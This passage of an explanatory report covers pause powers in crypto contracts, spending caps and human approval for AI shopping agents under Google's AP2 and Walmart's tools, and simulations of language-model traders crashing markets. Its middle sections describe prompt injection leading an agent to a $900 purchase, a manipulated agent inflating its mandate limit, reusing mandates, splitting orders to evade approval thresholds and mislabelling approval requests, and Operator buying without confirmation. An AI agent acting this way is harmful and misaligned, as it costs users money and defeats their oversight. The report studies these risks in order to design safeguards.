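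Ethereum users who opposed the fork could keep using a version of the ledger without the change, though its coins have always been worth much less than those on the changed version. Traders on a conventional exchange do not have this option. When the London Metal Exchange cancelled nickel trades, the sellers could only sue.

### The dispute over emergency powers

Supporters of emergency powers point to the size of the losses. Elem and Talmon count $9.6 billion lost in the 601 incidents where such powers could have helped, about 80% of it in fewer than 50 of them. The victims are often ordinary depositors who could not have found the flaw themselves. A power used only once every few years could still be worth having if it stopped one of the largest thefts.

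The oldest objection is censorship, since the power to freeze a thief's money can be used against anyone. Companies that issue dollar tokens already freeze funds for governments. In January 2026, Tether, the largest, froze $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company. People disagree about whether that was right, but it was not a response to faulty code. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability with small changes.

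Another objection is that thieves can steal the keys to an emergency power. Of the bridge thefts that Ahmadvand and colleagues studied, 10 involved the keys of someone who controlled the bridge, and another 11 involved enough signers' keys to approve a payment. Together these 21 thefts cost about $1.27 billion, more than a third of all losses. Keys that can only pause a contract are much less dangerous, because a thief can use them to stop payments but not to redirect them. Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore advise operators to keep the keys that stop a bridge separate from those that move its money.

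Even a pause key can do harm if its holder freezes customers' money indefinitely. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) describes a pause that ends automatically at a deadline and cannot be used again for some time afterwards. Someone who stole the key could then cause an interruption but not a permanent freeze. However, anyone repairing a flaw must finish before the deadline.

Critics also object that emergency powers break the promise that payments are final. A seller who ships goods after receiving a payment on a blockchain relies on that payment not being reversed. A rollback would reverse such payments. The interventions so far have mostly left them in place, because they took money from thieves' own accounts rather than from people who had since received it.

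Elem and Talmon propose a way to quantify the dispute. The expected cost of an emergency power is the standing cost of trusting its holders, plus the probability of an attack multiplied by the sum of the loss before the power takes effect and the disruption it causes. If a contract holds $100 million and has a 4% chance each year of an attack that would empty it, the expected loss without a pause function is $4 million a year. If the thief takes $1 million a minute, a pause after 30 minutes limits the loss to $30 million. With $2 million of disruption, the expected cost is $1.28 million a year before the standing cost is added. The pause is therefore worth having if its standing cost is below $2.72 million a year.

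But if the thief can take everything in one transaction, the pause saves nothing and still causes disruption, so the contract would be better without it. If the holders can also rewrite the contract, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals their keys and takes everything, the standing cost is at least $1 million. Elem and Talmon admit that nobody can measure most of these quantities with confidence, but the calculation still shows that whether a pause is worth having depends mainly on how fast thieves can act.

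Public opinion does not settle the matter either. Elem and Talmon used a program to score the tone of 271 online posts about interventions from -1 to 1. They read the average of 0.028 as a tendency to accept interventions, but it is closer to neutral. Posts about recovering stolen money scored well, while posts about emergency pauses scored badly, even though recovery often depends on a pause.

Some projects try to satisfy both sides by giving up their powers after a while. StakeWise, which issues tokens backed by ether, recovered $20.7 million after the Balancer theft by destroying the tokens in the thief's account and issuing new ones. It then started a vote on giving up that power. Balancer had earlier set the pause functions in its pools to expire. During the theft in November 2025, its team paused the newer pools but could not pause the older ones, where the function had expired.

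## Spending caps and human approval for purchasing agents

A shopper who gives an AI agent a payment card has to decide how much control to keep, much as StakeWise and Balancer had to decide how much power to keep over other people's money, and for how long. The shopper can cap what the agent spends, approve every purchase, or approve only the larger ones. A cap limits how much one agent can lose, but the agent can still buy the wrong thing, and thousands of agents can buy the same thing at once. Approval can catch a wrong purchase, but only if the shopper reads the request and answers in time.

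### How Google's protocol authorises a purchase

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for the messages that agents, shops and payment companies send each other. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in.

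The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorised. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two types. A checkout mandate states what the agent may buy and from whom, and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate states how much the agent may pay, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either type can be open, listing conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular purchase.

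In one of the documentation's examples, an agent may buy one pair of gold trainers in a women's size 9, from one named merchant, for no more than $200, within an hour. The agent drafts both open mandates from the user's request. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows them to the user, who approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and can then leave. The signed mandates include the agent's digital key, so another agent that stole them could not use them.

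The agent finds the trainers for $199, and the merchant sends it a signed record of the item and price. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase and sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks that the payment meets the conditions and issues a token valid only for this purchase. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks the item and the merchant's name against the user's conditions. The merchant's payment processor then checks that the token matches the purchase and takes the money. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

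If the user is available when the agent is ready to buy, the procedure is shorter. The user sees the final basket on the trusted surface and signs the closed mandates directly.

AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires every check to run in deterministic code, even at a merchant that uses a language model to talk to agents. This is because the documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and so treats every agent as a possible attacker. If hidden text on a web page leads an agent to try to buy a $900 watch, the wallet should refuse because $900 is over the limit, and the merchant should refuse because the user did not list a watch.

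The user still has to notice if the conditions themselves are wrong. The agent drafts the mandates, so a manipulated agent could write in a limit of $2,000 when the user said $200. The trusted surface would accurately display $2,000, but it cannot check that amount against what the user said earlier.

### What the mandates can limit

Four types of limit matter for a purchasing agent, and AP2 covers three of them.

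| Type of limit | What it restricts | Equivalent in AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | The size of one purchase | A maximum amount |
| Cumulative | Total spending | A budget for repeated purchases under one mandate |
| Rate | How often the agent buys | A minimum interval and a maximum number of purchases |
| Credit | How much the customer can owe | None, because the card issuer sets it |

A mandate can also list acceptable merchants, cards and items. In another example from the documentation, the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. The merchant must reject a basket that contains both pairs of shoes or no socks.

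The rate limit is designed for subscriptions and regular orders. The user can let the agent buy daily, weekly, monthly or at a few longer intervals, or "on demand", with no minimum interval. A mandate cannot cap purchases at ten an hour, for example, so the wallet, the merchant or the agent's own software would have to enforce such a limit.

The budget covers the whole life of the mandate, so someone who wants a daily cap needs a new mandate every day or a cap set in the wallet. Mandates can have an expiry time, and AP2 recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish its task.

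The protocol relies partly on the agent itself to avoid using a mandate twice, which is a weakness. The agent must not present a mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the earlier purchase. But a manipulated agent is the most likely to break this rule, and AP2 permits but does not require wallets, card networks and processors to reject overlapping purchases. If they don't, and the language model can use the signing key freely, the $200 mandate could pay for several $199 pairs of trainers. The documentation sensibly suggests having ordinary code hold the key and check each purchase before signing.

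The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for one purchase in cents, but one example sets it at 100.50. It does not define the unit for the budget, and the example of 1000.00 looks like dollars. If one company's software wrote a $500 budget as 50,000 cents and another's read it as dollars, the cap would be $50,000. Citigroup's trader made a similar mistake by typing an amount of money into a field for the number of units. The protocol is still at version 0.2, so there is time to fix this, but the inconsistency shows that a limit outside the language model can still be wrong.

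### Card networks and stablecoins

Card networks are building their own schemes for agents. Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it can make payments under Agent Pay, according to Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce*. The agent then pays with an "agentic token" in place of the card number. Registration should make it easier to see which agent made a payment and to block that agent without cancelling the card. But registration doesn't limit how much an agent spends, so a cap still has to come from the token's terms, the bank or a mandate. A card network that receives an AP2 payment mandate must check the mandate's limits before it releases the means of payment.

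The bank's credit limit applies whatever the agent does, but it reflects how much the customer can repay, which may be far more than they want an agent to spend.

Another system, x402, lets software pay for web pages and online services, usually in stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, such as one dollar. A website answers the agent's request with a price, and the agent's software sends the request again with a signed payment. The signature fixes the amount and the recipient, so the website cannot take more, but it does not limit how many payments the agent signs. That limit has to come from the wallet, and the simplest way to set one is to keep little money in it.

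A limit on each transaction does little when payments are this small. An agent stuck in a loop that pays one cent ten times a second spends $360 an hour, although each payment is far below a $50 limit. Developers can combine x402 with mandates, and AP2's documentation links to sample code in which an agent pays through x402 with no person present.

### Walmart's Agent Profiles

Some retailers let customers set limits on their agents. On 21 October 2026 Walmart announced Agent Profiles and an Agent Gateway in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). A profile gives one agent its own identity within the customer's Walmart account. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, the customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy by itself up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, and can delete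 the profile at any time. The gateway connects agents directly to Walmart's systems, so they don't have to click through a website designed for people.

The profiles have launched, at least for some customers. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* reported in late November that Walmart had started to introduce them. Muse, Meta's agent, could buy through the gateway from 23 or 24 November, depending on the report. Walmart had said the tools would be open to all account holders, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. But etailment's *Walmart* (2026) describes the service with Muse as an early, invitation-only test version that Walmart can suspend at any time.

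According to etailment, only the customer can choose the payment card. The agent cannot add or change one and never receives the full card details. Inside the gateway, the agent can complete a purchase alone if it stays within the customer's limits, though Walmart may still ask for approval. Because these controls are in Walmart's own systems, they would still apply to an agent that ignored its instructions.

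Outside the gateway, Walmart requires a person to approve every purchase by an agent. That rule is harder to enforce, because an agent that clicks through the ordinary website can look like a customer. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this in November 2025, accusing it of using an agent to make purchases covertly on Amazon's site. The Straits Times reported that Amazon now blocks outside shopping agents, including Muse. Blocking protects Amazon from mistakes by the agents it detects, but its customers lose a service that some evidently want.

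It is also unclear whether Walmart's spending limit applies to each order or to all orders together. Digiday writes that the agent can spend up to the chosen amount without seeking approval each time, which could mean either. A faulty agent that tries to place ten $190 orders under a $200 limit would spend $1,900 if the limit applies to each order, but only $190 if the limit is cumulative, because Walmart would stop the second order.

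### How much an agent can lose before someone looks

Suppose an agent may spend up to $50 per purchase and make up to ten purchases a minute. If a fault makes it buy as much as it can and its principal doesn't check on it for 30 minutes, it will make 300 purchases and spend $15,000. A daily cap of $500 would stop it after the first minute.

In general, the loss is the limit per purchase multiplied by the number of purchases made before someone notices, up to whatever remains of the cumulative cap. The table shows this loss for several combinations, assuming the agent starts with its caps unused and makes its first purchase immediately.

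| Limits on the agent | Loss after 30 minutes | Loss after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per purchase, 10 purchases a minute | $15,000 | $720,000 |
| The same, with $5,000 of credit left on the card | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $50 per purchase, one purchase an hour | $50 | $1,200 |
| $50 per purchase, 10 purchases a minute, $500 a day | $500 | $500 |

A rate limit gives the principal time to notice a fault, so it helps only if the principal is paying attention. A cumulative cap works even if nobody is watching, until it resets. If a $500 cap resets at midnight, a faulty agent can spend $500 at 11:59 p.m. and another $500 two minutes later. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period prevents this, but the agent could still spend $1,500 over a three-day weekend. An AP2 budget of $500 would stop it permanently once it had spent that amount.

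How well a cap limits an agent's total spending also depends on where it is set. A Walmart profile limits purchases at Walmart, and an AP2 budget limits purchases under one mandate. An agent with five mandates of $500 each can spend $2,500 without exceeding any of them. The bank or wallet handles payments to every shop, so it is the best place for an overall cap. Robinhood's virtual card works this way if the customer gives the agent no other card.

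Low caps are inconvenient. A $500 daily cap blocks a $700 plane ticket, and a customer who raises it to $1,000 for the ticket may forget to lower it again, as Citigroup did with one of its controls. A separate one-day mandate for the ticket avoids this, but it takes effort to set up, and many customers will probably choose one high cap and leave it in place.

### Purchases that need a person's approval

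In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, described a case in which no spending cap would have helped. He asked Operator, an early shopping agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and a tip, without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to seek confirmation before a purchase, but the agent had to recognise when to ask. A shop or wallet that required Fowler's approval would have stopped the order, whatever the agent decided.

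A more recent test shows approval working as intended. In Tom's Guide's *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*, a reviewer asked Muse for a gift for a husband who does a lot of yard work. Muse asked about the budget, suggested several items and paused before buying. The husband already owned many of them. Any of these would have fit the budget, so only someone who knew what he owned could have rejected them.

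Asking about every purchase would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent, so many customers will prefer a confirmation threshold, an order size above which the agent must ask for approval. An agent can get around a threshold by splitting a purchase. If the threshold is $200 and the agent wants eight items at $60 each, a single $480 order would need approval, but two orders of $180 and one of $120 would not. The agent would also split the purchase, without intending to avoid the threshold, if three shops each offered the best price on some of the items.

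The remedy is to apply the threshold to the total spent since the customer's last approval. The first $180 order goes through, but the second brings the total to $360, so the customer gets an approval request. If the items come from different shops, only the wallet or the bank can track this total.

People may also approve requests without reading them, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings, so asking less often might work better. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases a year, of which ten are mistakes, and two of those mistakes cost more than $100 each. A customer who has to approve every purchase might carefully read one request in ten. That would catch one of the ten mistakes on average, with about a one in five chance of catching at least one of the two expensive ones. If the agent asks only about purchases over $100, the customer might carefully read eight requests in ten and catch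 1.6 of the two expensive mistakes on average, but none of the cheaper ones.

These reading rates are invented, and the result depends on them. If people read rare requests no more carefully than frequent ones, asking less often catches fewer mistakes. A company that runs agents could measure how carefully customers read requests by occasionally sending them one that is plainly wrong, such as an order for ten identical kettles, counting how many approve it, and cancelling those orders.

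If the agent writes the approval request, a manipulated agent could describe a gift card as a dog toy. Under AP2, the trusted surface shows the actual contents of the mandate, so the customer gets accurate information, though they may approve the purchase without reading it.

### Approval in advance

Waiting for approval can also make the customer miss the purchase. AP2's documentation includes the example of a request to buy two concert tickets close to the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. If the tickets sell out in five minutes and the customer takes 20 minutes to answer, an agent that has to ask first will miss them.

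An open mandate solves this by moving the approval to before the sale, when the customer has time to think. But the customer must then describe an acceptable purchase without seeing it. Code can easily check the $1,000 limit, but not "close to the stage", unless the customer lists the acceptable rows. If the merchant is unsure whether its goods fit the request, it can require the customer to come back and confirm.

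A wallet or merchant that cannot confirm that a purchase meets the conditions can also send it back to the customer for direct approval. The condition then works like a soft limit that the customer, not the purchasing agent, can override.

The price might change while a request is waiting for the customer's answer. Each closed checkout mandate contains a digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed record of the basket, and the merchant must check that the fingerprint matches the latest version of that record. If the price goes from $180 to $210 before the customer answers, the approval for $180 no longer works, and the agent has to ask again.

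Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 allow a customer to consent in advance to a series of payments, and later to withdraw that consent for future payments. This fits a monthly subscription well, but it is less clear how it applies to an instruction such as "buy household supplies when they run low", where the customer has not chosen the shops, dates or amounts. A mandate with a budget, a list of shops and an expiry date would give a bank or a court much clearer evidence of what the customer had agreed to.

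### Misleading an agent within its limits

The checks on mandates do not ensure that an agent chooses products well. According to AP2's documentation, an attacker might still persuade an agent to make a poor choice, and the protocol is meant only to limit the damage. The attacker may not need hidden instructions, because the order in which a shop lists its products can affect what an agent buys.

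Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* describes a test in which nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shopped from the same six sets of products. Each set could include an obviously fake deal, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price of a fifth to a quarter of the usual one. The models bought the fake deal 65% of the time when it came first in the list and 34% of the time when it came anywhere else.

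The test was small, did not include Muse and had no human shoppers for comparison, so it does not show that agents are easier to fool than people. But even the lower figure is worrying, because the deal was meant to be obviously fake.

A spending cap does not stop a fake offer at a low price, and a confirmation threshold may make the problem worse. If a customer must approve purchases over $100, a genuine $400 television needs approval, but a fake offer of the same television for $90 does not. The threshold is based on the assumption that expensive purchases are the risky ones, but a fraudulent seller can avoid it by charging less. For goods that have a usual price, a wallet could also require approval when an offer is far below it. A list of approved merchants would help too, if those merchants check their sellers.

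The shop has some of the same influence. Walmart selects which products Muse sees and has not said how it ranks them for agents. According to Search Engine Journal, a Walmart executive told investors in March that when another company's agent communicates with Sparky, Walmart's own shopping assistant, Sparky selects which items to show and in what order. He also said that advertisers pay Walmart for sales. This doesn't show that Muse's results contain advertising or that Walmart puts worse products first, but a customer who sees only the agent's final choice cannot easily tell whether either is happening.

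AP2 offers customers some protection in negotiations. The price limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet and the payment companies, so a merchant setting a price does not normally see it. A shop that knew the agent could pay $200 would have little reason to offer the trainers for $150. However, the protocol lets a merchant process its own payments, and such a merchant could learn the limit after the first sale and use it to price the next.

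### Many agents under their caps

Even if every cap works, the combined purchases can be very large. For example, 100,000 agents with a daily cap of $500 each could order $50 million of one product in a day. That many agents is plausible, since people have downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, according to an estimate in The Straits Times, although many of them may not use it to shop.

Suppose a false report says a $500 games console is about to go out of production, and 100,000 agents order one each when shops have only 20,000 in stock. Every customer has signed a valid mandate, every payment is within its cap, and a rule of one console per customer makes no difference. The price may not move at first, because shops set it, but the consoles sell out and resellers can charge more. Shops that accepted too many orders have to cancel some, and a manufacturer that trusted the order figures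 might make far too many consoles.

Lowering the caps is a poor solution because a $50 cap would limit the same agents to $5 million of orders but prevent any of them from buying a console. It is also hard to call any one of these purchases wrong, since 100,000 people might really want the same console before Christmas. The wallet and the merchant each check one customer's purchase against that customer's conditions, and AP2 does not require anyone to add up the orders of different customers. A large shop could add up its own orders, but if the orders were spread over 50 shops, each would receive about 2,000 and might mistake them for ordinary strong sales.

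## Testing exchange pauses on simulated language-model traders

Stock exchanges' price bands do react to the combined orders of many customers, because they respond to the price, whichever brokers the orders came through. Wang and Saxena tested whether the American version would stop a crash caused by AI agents. In their simulated market, a fake headline led 400 agents to push the price down by about 8%, and the band never triggered a pause. An automatic freeze on the agents' orders and a limit on their losses worked much better. The paper is a preprint, and some of its results depend heavily on details of the simulation.

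### How three models reacted to news and prices

Wang and Saxena first measured how three language models trade: OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash (Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini for short). Each model received 108 market snapshots, three times each, and had to buy, sell or hold each time. A snapshot gave the recent prices of one large company's shares, which had moved by between -6% and +6% in five minutes. The model held 300 shares, either just bought or already worth 3% less than they had cost. Half the snapshots also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

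When the report was present, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position had already lost money (in 89% of cases after a 6% fall). Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

The models also received four real hoaxes. All three models sold every time they saw the fake Emulex press release of 2000. Luna was more careful with a false 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and nearly all of those replies noted that the news needed confirmation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases.

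Gemini seems to have recognised one of the hoaxes. When the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and most of the replies in which it didn't sell mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A test that replays famous events can therefore make a model look more careful than it would be with a new hoax.

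### The simulated market

The market has one share with a constant true value of $100 and runs for an hour in one-second steps. Each second, the price changes as follows:

change in price = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

The price impact, λ, is $0.0004 per share in a calm market, so 1,000 shares of net selling lower the price by $0.40. After a volatile minute, λ rises up to fivefold to imitate the loss of liquidity in May 2010. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above.

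The effect of steady selling is easy to estimate from these numbers. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second. Value traders buy at that rate when the price is $2.50 below the shares' true value, so the price should settle at about $97.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%.

Each agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as TradingAgents, a popular academic trading program, takes to make one. The agents' decisions are staggered, and each agent buys, sells or holds with the probabilities measured for its model. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times with three shocks.

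| Shock | What happens | Fall without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 14 in 15 agents, on average, see the report of an SEC investigation | 0.1% |
| Sell program | Someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% |
| Outside crash | Someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% |

### How many agents it takes

Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The fake headline rarely caused one when there were only 100 DeepSeek agents (2% of runs), but it did so in 30% of runs when there were 150 agents and in 92% when there were 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused a flash crash in every run, for all three models.

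Four hundred agents together own 120,000 shares, as many as the sell program sells, but they do more damage because they sell within about four minutes instead of ten. If 14 in 15 of them sell, they sell about 467 shares a second, and value traders would buy at that rate once the price fell to about $94.20. The price fell further, to an average low of $90.40, probably because some orders arrived close together. A 300-share sale moves the price by 12 cents in a calm market but by up to 60 cents once liquidity has thinned. Consistent with this explanation, 200 agents no longer crashed the market when each split its sale into four orders, but 400 agents still crashed it every time.

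The sell program could cause a crash without false news. DeepSeek agents sold as the price fell. With 200 of them, 32% of runs ended in a flash crash, and with 300, 94% did. Gemini agents bought some of the shares as the price fell, so it took 800 of them to cause a crash in 92% of runs. Luna agents had no effect because they did not react to prices alone.

DeepSeek agents also made the outside crash worse. The average fall grew from 9.2% to 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. With 400 faster agents, which decided every 60 seconds, the fall reached 35.9%, because more of them sold before value traders could absorb the earlier sales.

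The probabilities behind these results come from only nine answers for each market situation. Wang and Saxena tested how much this matters by drawing new samples from the nine answers. The outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents hardly changed, ranging from 15.8% to 18.1%. But with 800 Gemini agents, the share of sell-program runs that crashed ranged from 0% to 100%, so the 92% figure is very uncertain. The headline result held up better in a separate check, where Luna made a fresh decision for each agent at the simulated prices and 200 agents again crashed the market in nine runs out of ten.

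### What each control achieved

Wang and Saxena compared four controls:

- The order freeze stops all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Ordinary code applies it without calling a language model.
- The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position, or about $900. A cap of 300 shares per agent comes with it.
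- The source check lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it.
- The price band copies the American 5% band for large companies, with the same 15-second wait and five-minute pause, but it moves continuously with the five-minute average.

The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
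| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Price band | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The source check works only against false news, and it has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. The check would also have to examine more than the source's name, which probably would not have exposed the real hoaxes. Those came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

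The loss limit did little to stop the first sales after the headline, because the agents making them had not yet lost anything, and 6% of runs still crashed. It worked better when the price fell first, partly because Wang and Saxena set it at a 3% loss. DeepSeek sells on falling prices mainly when its position is losing money, so a 6% limit would give it more time to sell before the limit stopped it.

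The order freeze did best overall, but it was also by far the most sensitive. The random noise has a standard deviation of one cent a second, which adds up to at most about eight cents over a minute because value traders push the price back. The freeze triggers at three standard deviations, so a fall of less than a quarter of 1% can set it off, while the price band allows a fall of up to 5% from the average. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the freeze's advantage came from freezing only the agents and how much came from acting much earlier.

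### Why selling at a loss was worse than stopping

Many investors would expect a loss limit to sell the shares, as a stop-loss order does. Wang and Saxena tested this version with the same 3% threshold, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The 50 exceptions were probably the runs in which Luna agents faced the sell program, since the 2.6% fall in those runs would not normally reach the threshold.

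A stop-loss sells without waiting for the model's next decision. If 25 agents reach their thresholds together, they sell 7,500 shares and lower the price by another $3, even in a calm market. The lower price triggers more stop-losses. If all 400 agents sold at once, their 120,000 shares would lower the price by $48, and by more once liquidity had thinned. At $90, value traders buy only 800 shares a second, so they would need two and a half minutes to buy them all.

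An agent that stops trading at a 3% loss does not add to this selling. Its principal keeps the shares, which regain their full value when the price recovers. In this market, the price always recovers unless the true value changes.

The simulation probably exaggerates how easily stop-losses cause a collapse, since real investors choose different thresholds and many choose none. The order freeze did not help either, because Wang and Saxena let stop-loss sales bypass it. The outside crash still turned into a collapse in all 150 runs. This result does not show that a pause like the five-second one in Chicago on 6 May 2010 would fail, because that pause held back stop-loss orders too.

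### The price of false halts

The order freeze sometimes triggered without a shock, an average of 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, which trade more. At ten minutes each, Gemini's freezes would take up about 24 minutes of the hour. One share would have about 16 freezes in a trading day of six and a half hours, compared with about 43 price-band pauses a day in the whole American market in 2025. A freeze is less disruptive than a pause, though, because everyone else can keep trading.

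Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five cut the rates to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. With the loss limit also on, each shock's fall stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents. Large moves occur more often in real prices than in the simulation's random noise, so false freezes would probably be more common in practice.

With both the freeze and the loss limit, Gemini agents traded 4.1% of their holdings an hour instead of 9.8%. The 300-share cap caused most of this drop, because agents that already held 300 shares could not buy more. With a cap of 600, trading returned to 9.8%.

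### Why the price band started no pause

The headline did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs, which covered all three models with 200 and 400 agents. Wang and Saxena explain that the agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the five-minute average and the band based on it fall along with the price.

Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The last five minutes then include one minute at $100 and four minutes averaging $96, so the five-minute average is $96.80. The lower band is 5% below that, at $91.96, and the price has stayed just above it.

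But the real reference price moves only in steps of at least 1%, and no more than once every 30 seconds. The table compares the two versions for this fall.

| Minutes into the fall | Price without a band | Simulated band | Band under the real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $95.00 | $95.00 |
| 1 | $98.00 | $94.81 | $95.00 |
| 2 | $96.00 | $94.24 | $95.00 |
| 3 | $94.00 | $93.29 | $94.05 |
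| 4 | $92.00 | $91.96 | Already reached |

Under the real rule, the reference price drops to $99 after about 134 seconds, and the price reaches the band at $94.05 about 44 seconds later. If the band stays there for 15 seconds and nobody buys all the shares on offer, trading pauses. If the reference price kept updating during those 15 seconds, the band would move down to about $93.10 after 11 seconds, and the price could keep falling without a pause.

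Even the simulated version only narrowly avoids a pause in this example. If the price kept falling at the same rate, it would reach the band about five seconds later. The simplification could therefore change the result for a large company's shares.

But the moving average may not be the whole explanation. The price band reduced the average fall after the headline from 9.6% to 8.2% without triggering any pauses. It must have done this by blocking some price moves, so in at least some runs the price must have reached the band and left it within 15 seconds. Value traders buy faster than the agents sell once the price is below about $94.20, which may be why the price didn't stay at the band. In a real order book, unsold shares remain on offer at the band until someone buys them or the sellers withdraw them, which could keep the price there longer.

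The simplification matters much less for small companies. The simulated market is about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share, and most such shares have a 10% band instead of the 5% band that Wang and Saxena used. In the example, the band would be at $90 or lower while the price fell to $92, so trading would not pause under either version of the rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence that price bands would fail to pause trading during a crash of this size in a small company's shares than in a large company's.

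### Clocks, market depth and true value

The simulated agents all take 240 seconds to decide, so their sales arrive within one four-minute period. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600. Real agents are likely to vary at least this much. But many people may set their agents to check the market at the same times, such as on the hour, which would bunch the orders together again.

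Giving the agents different instructions also helped in some cases. With five investor types, such as a day trader and a cautious retiree, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 4% of headline runs, but 400 still crashed it in every run. The instructions created a new problem among Luna agents, because those told to follow price trends sold as the price fell. With mixed types, 400 Luna agents turned the sell program into a crash in every run.

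Crashing a deeper market takes more agents. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash every time. Wang and Saxena compare this number with the more than 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood, of which 1,500 is about 1%. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of shares, while the average Robinhood agent account held only about $1,700. Together, the 1,500 agents hold $45 million, about 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts in October 2026. Crashing that simulated market would take about 26,000 average accounts, all holding only the same share. Even the original 400 agents hold as much as about 7,000 average accounts. Such a crash is therefore much less likely at present than the comparison suggests, except in the shares of very small companies.

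The constant true value may bias the results in both directions. The value traders know that the share is worth $100, never run out of money and buy more as the price falls. In May 2010, many buyers left the market instead, so a real crash could be deeper. With half as many value traders, the outside crash was 18.4% without agents and 31.6% with 400 agents.

A price that always recovers makes stopping look better than selling, so Wang and Saxena tested an 8% fall in the true value itself. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and their investors did worse than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. This test covers one sudden fall, after which value traders again know the right price. If a company's value kept falling for weeks, an agent that stopped at a 3% loss would leave its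 investor with the later losses too, unless a person decided to sell.

### Other experiments and Project Logos

Experiments with other designs suggest that language models do not all respond to losses in the same way. Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models in a simulated market with 20 trading periods in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026). In most of their markets, there were 20 agents, all running on the same model, and each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. A share paid an average of 0.7 units per period and cash earned 5%, so a share was worth 14 units, the amount of cash that would earn the same income.

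Ouyang and Sui's agents tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it, whereas DeepSeek often sold at a loss in Wang and Saxena's test. The set-up may explain the difference, since Ouyang and Sui's agents played many rounds and kept notes from one round to the next, while Wang and Saxena's models saw one snapshot at a time. Ouyang and Sui's agents also expected recent price movements to continue, which helped to create bubbles.

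Ouyang and Sui made the bubbles smaller or larger by changing the agents' instructions, and they propose that regulators use instructions as a safeguard. This would be inexpensive, but it works only if the model follows the instructions and customers leave them in place. Their simulated market sets one price per round, so it cannot show what happens when some agents react faster than others.

Other work suggests that agents make similar mistakes to one another. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment by Ross and colleagues in which agents that read the same misleading commentary mispriced shares together, and the more capable models acted more alike. In another study they cite, ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Central Banking reports that a European Central Bank paper found trading algorithms made market distress worse, whether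 they used language models or learned by trial and error.

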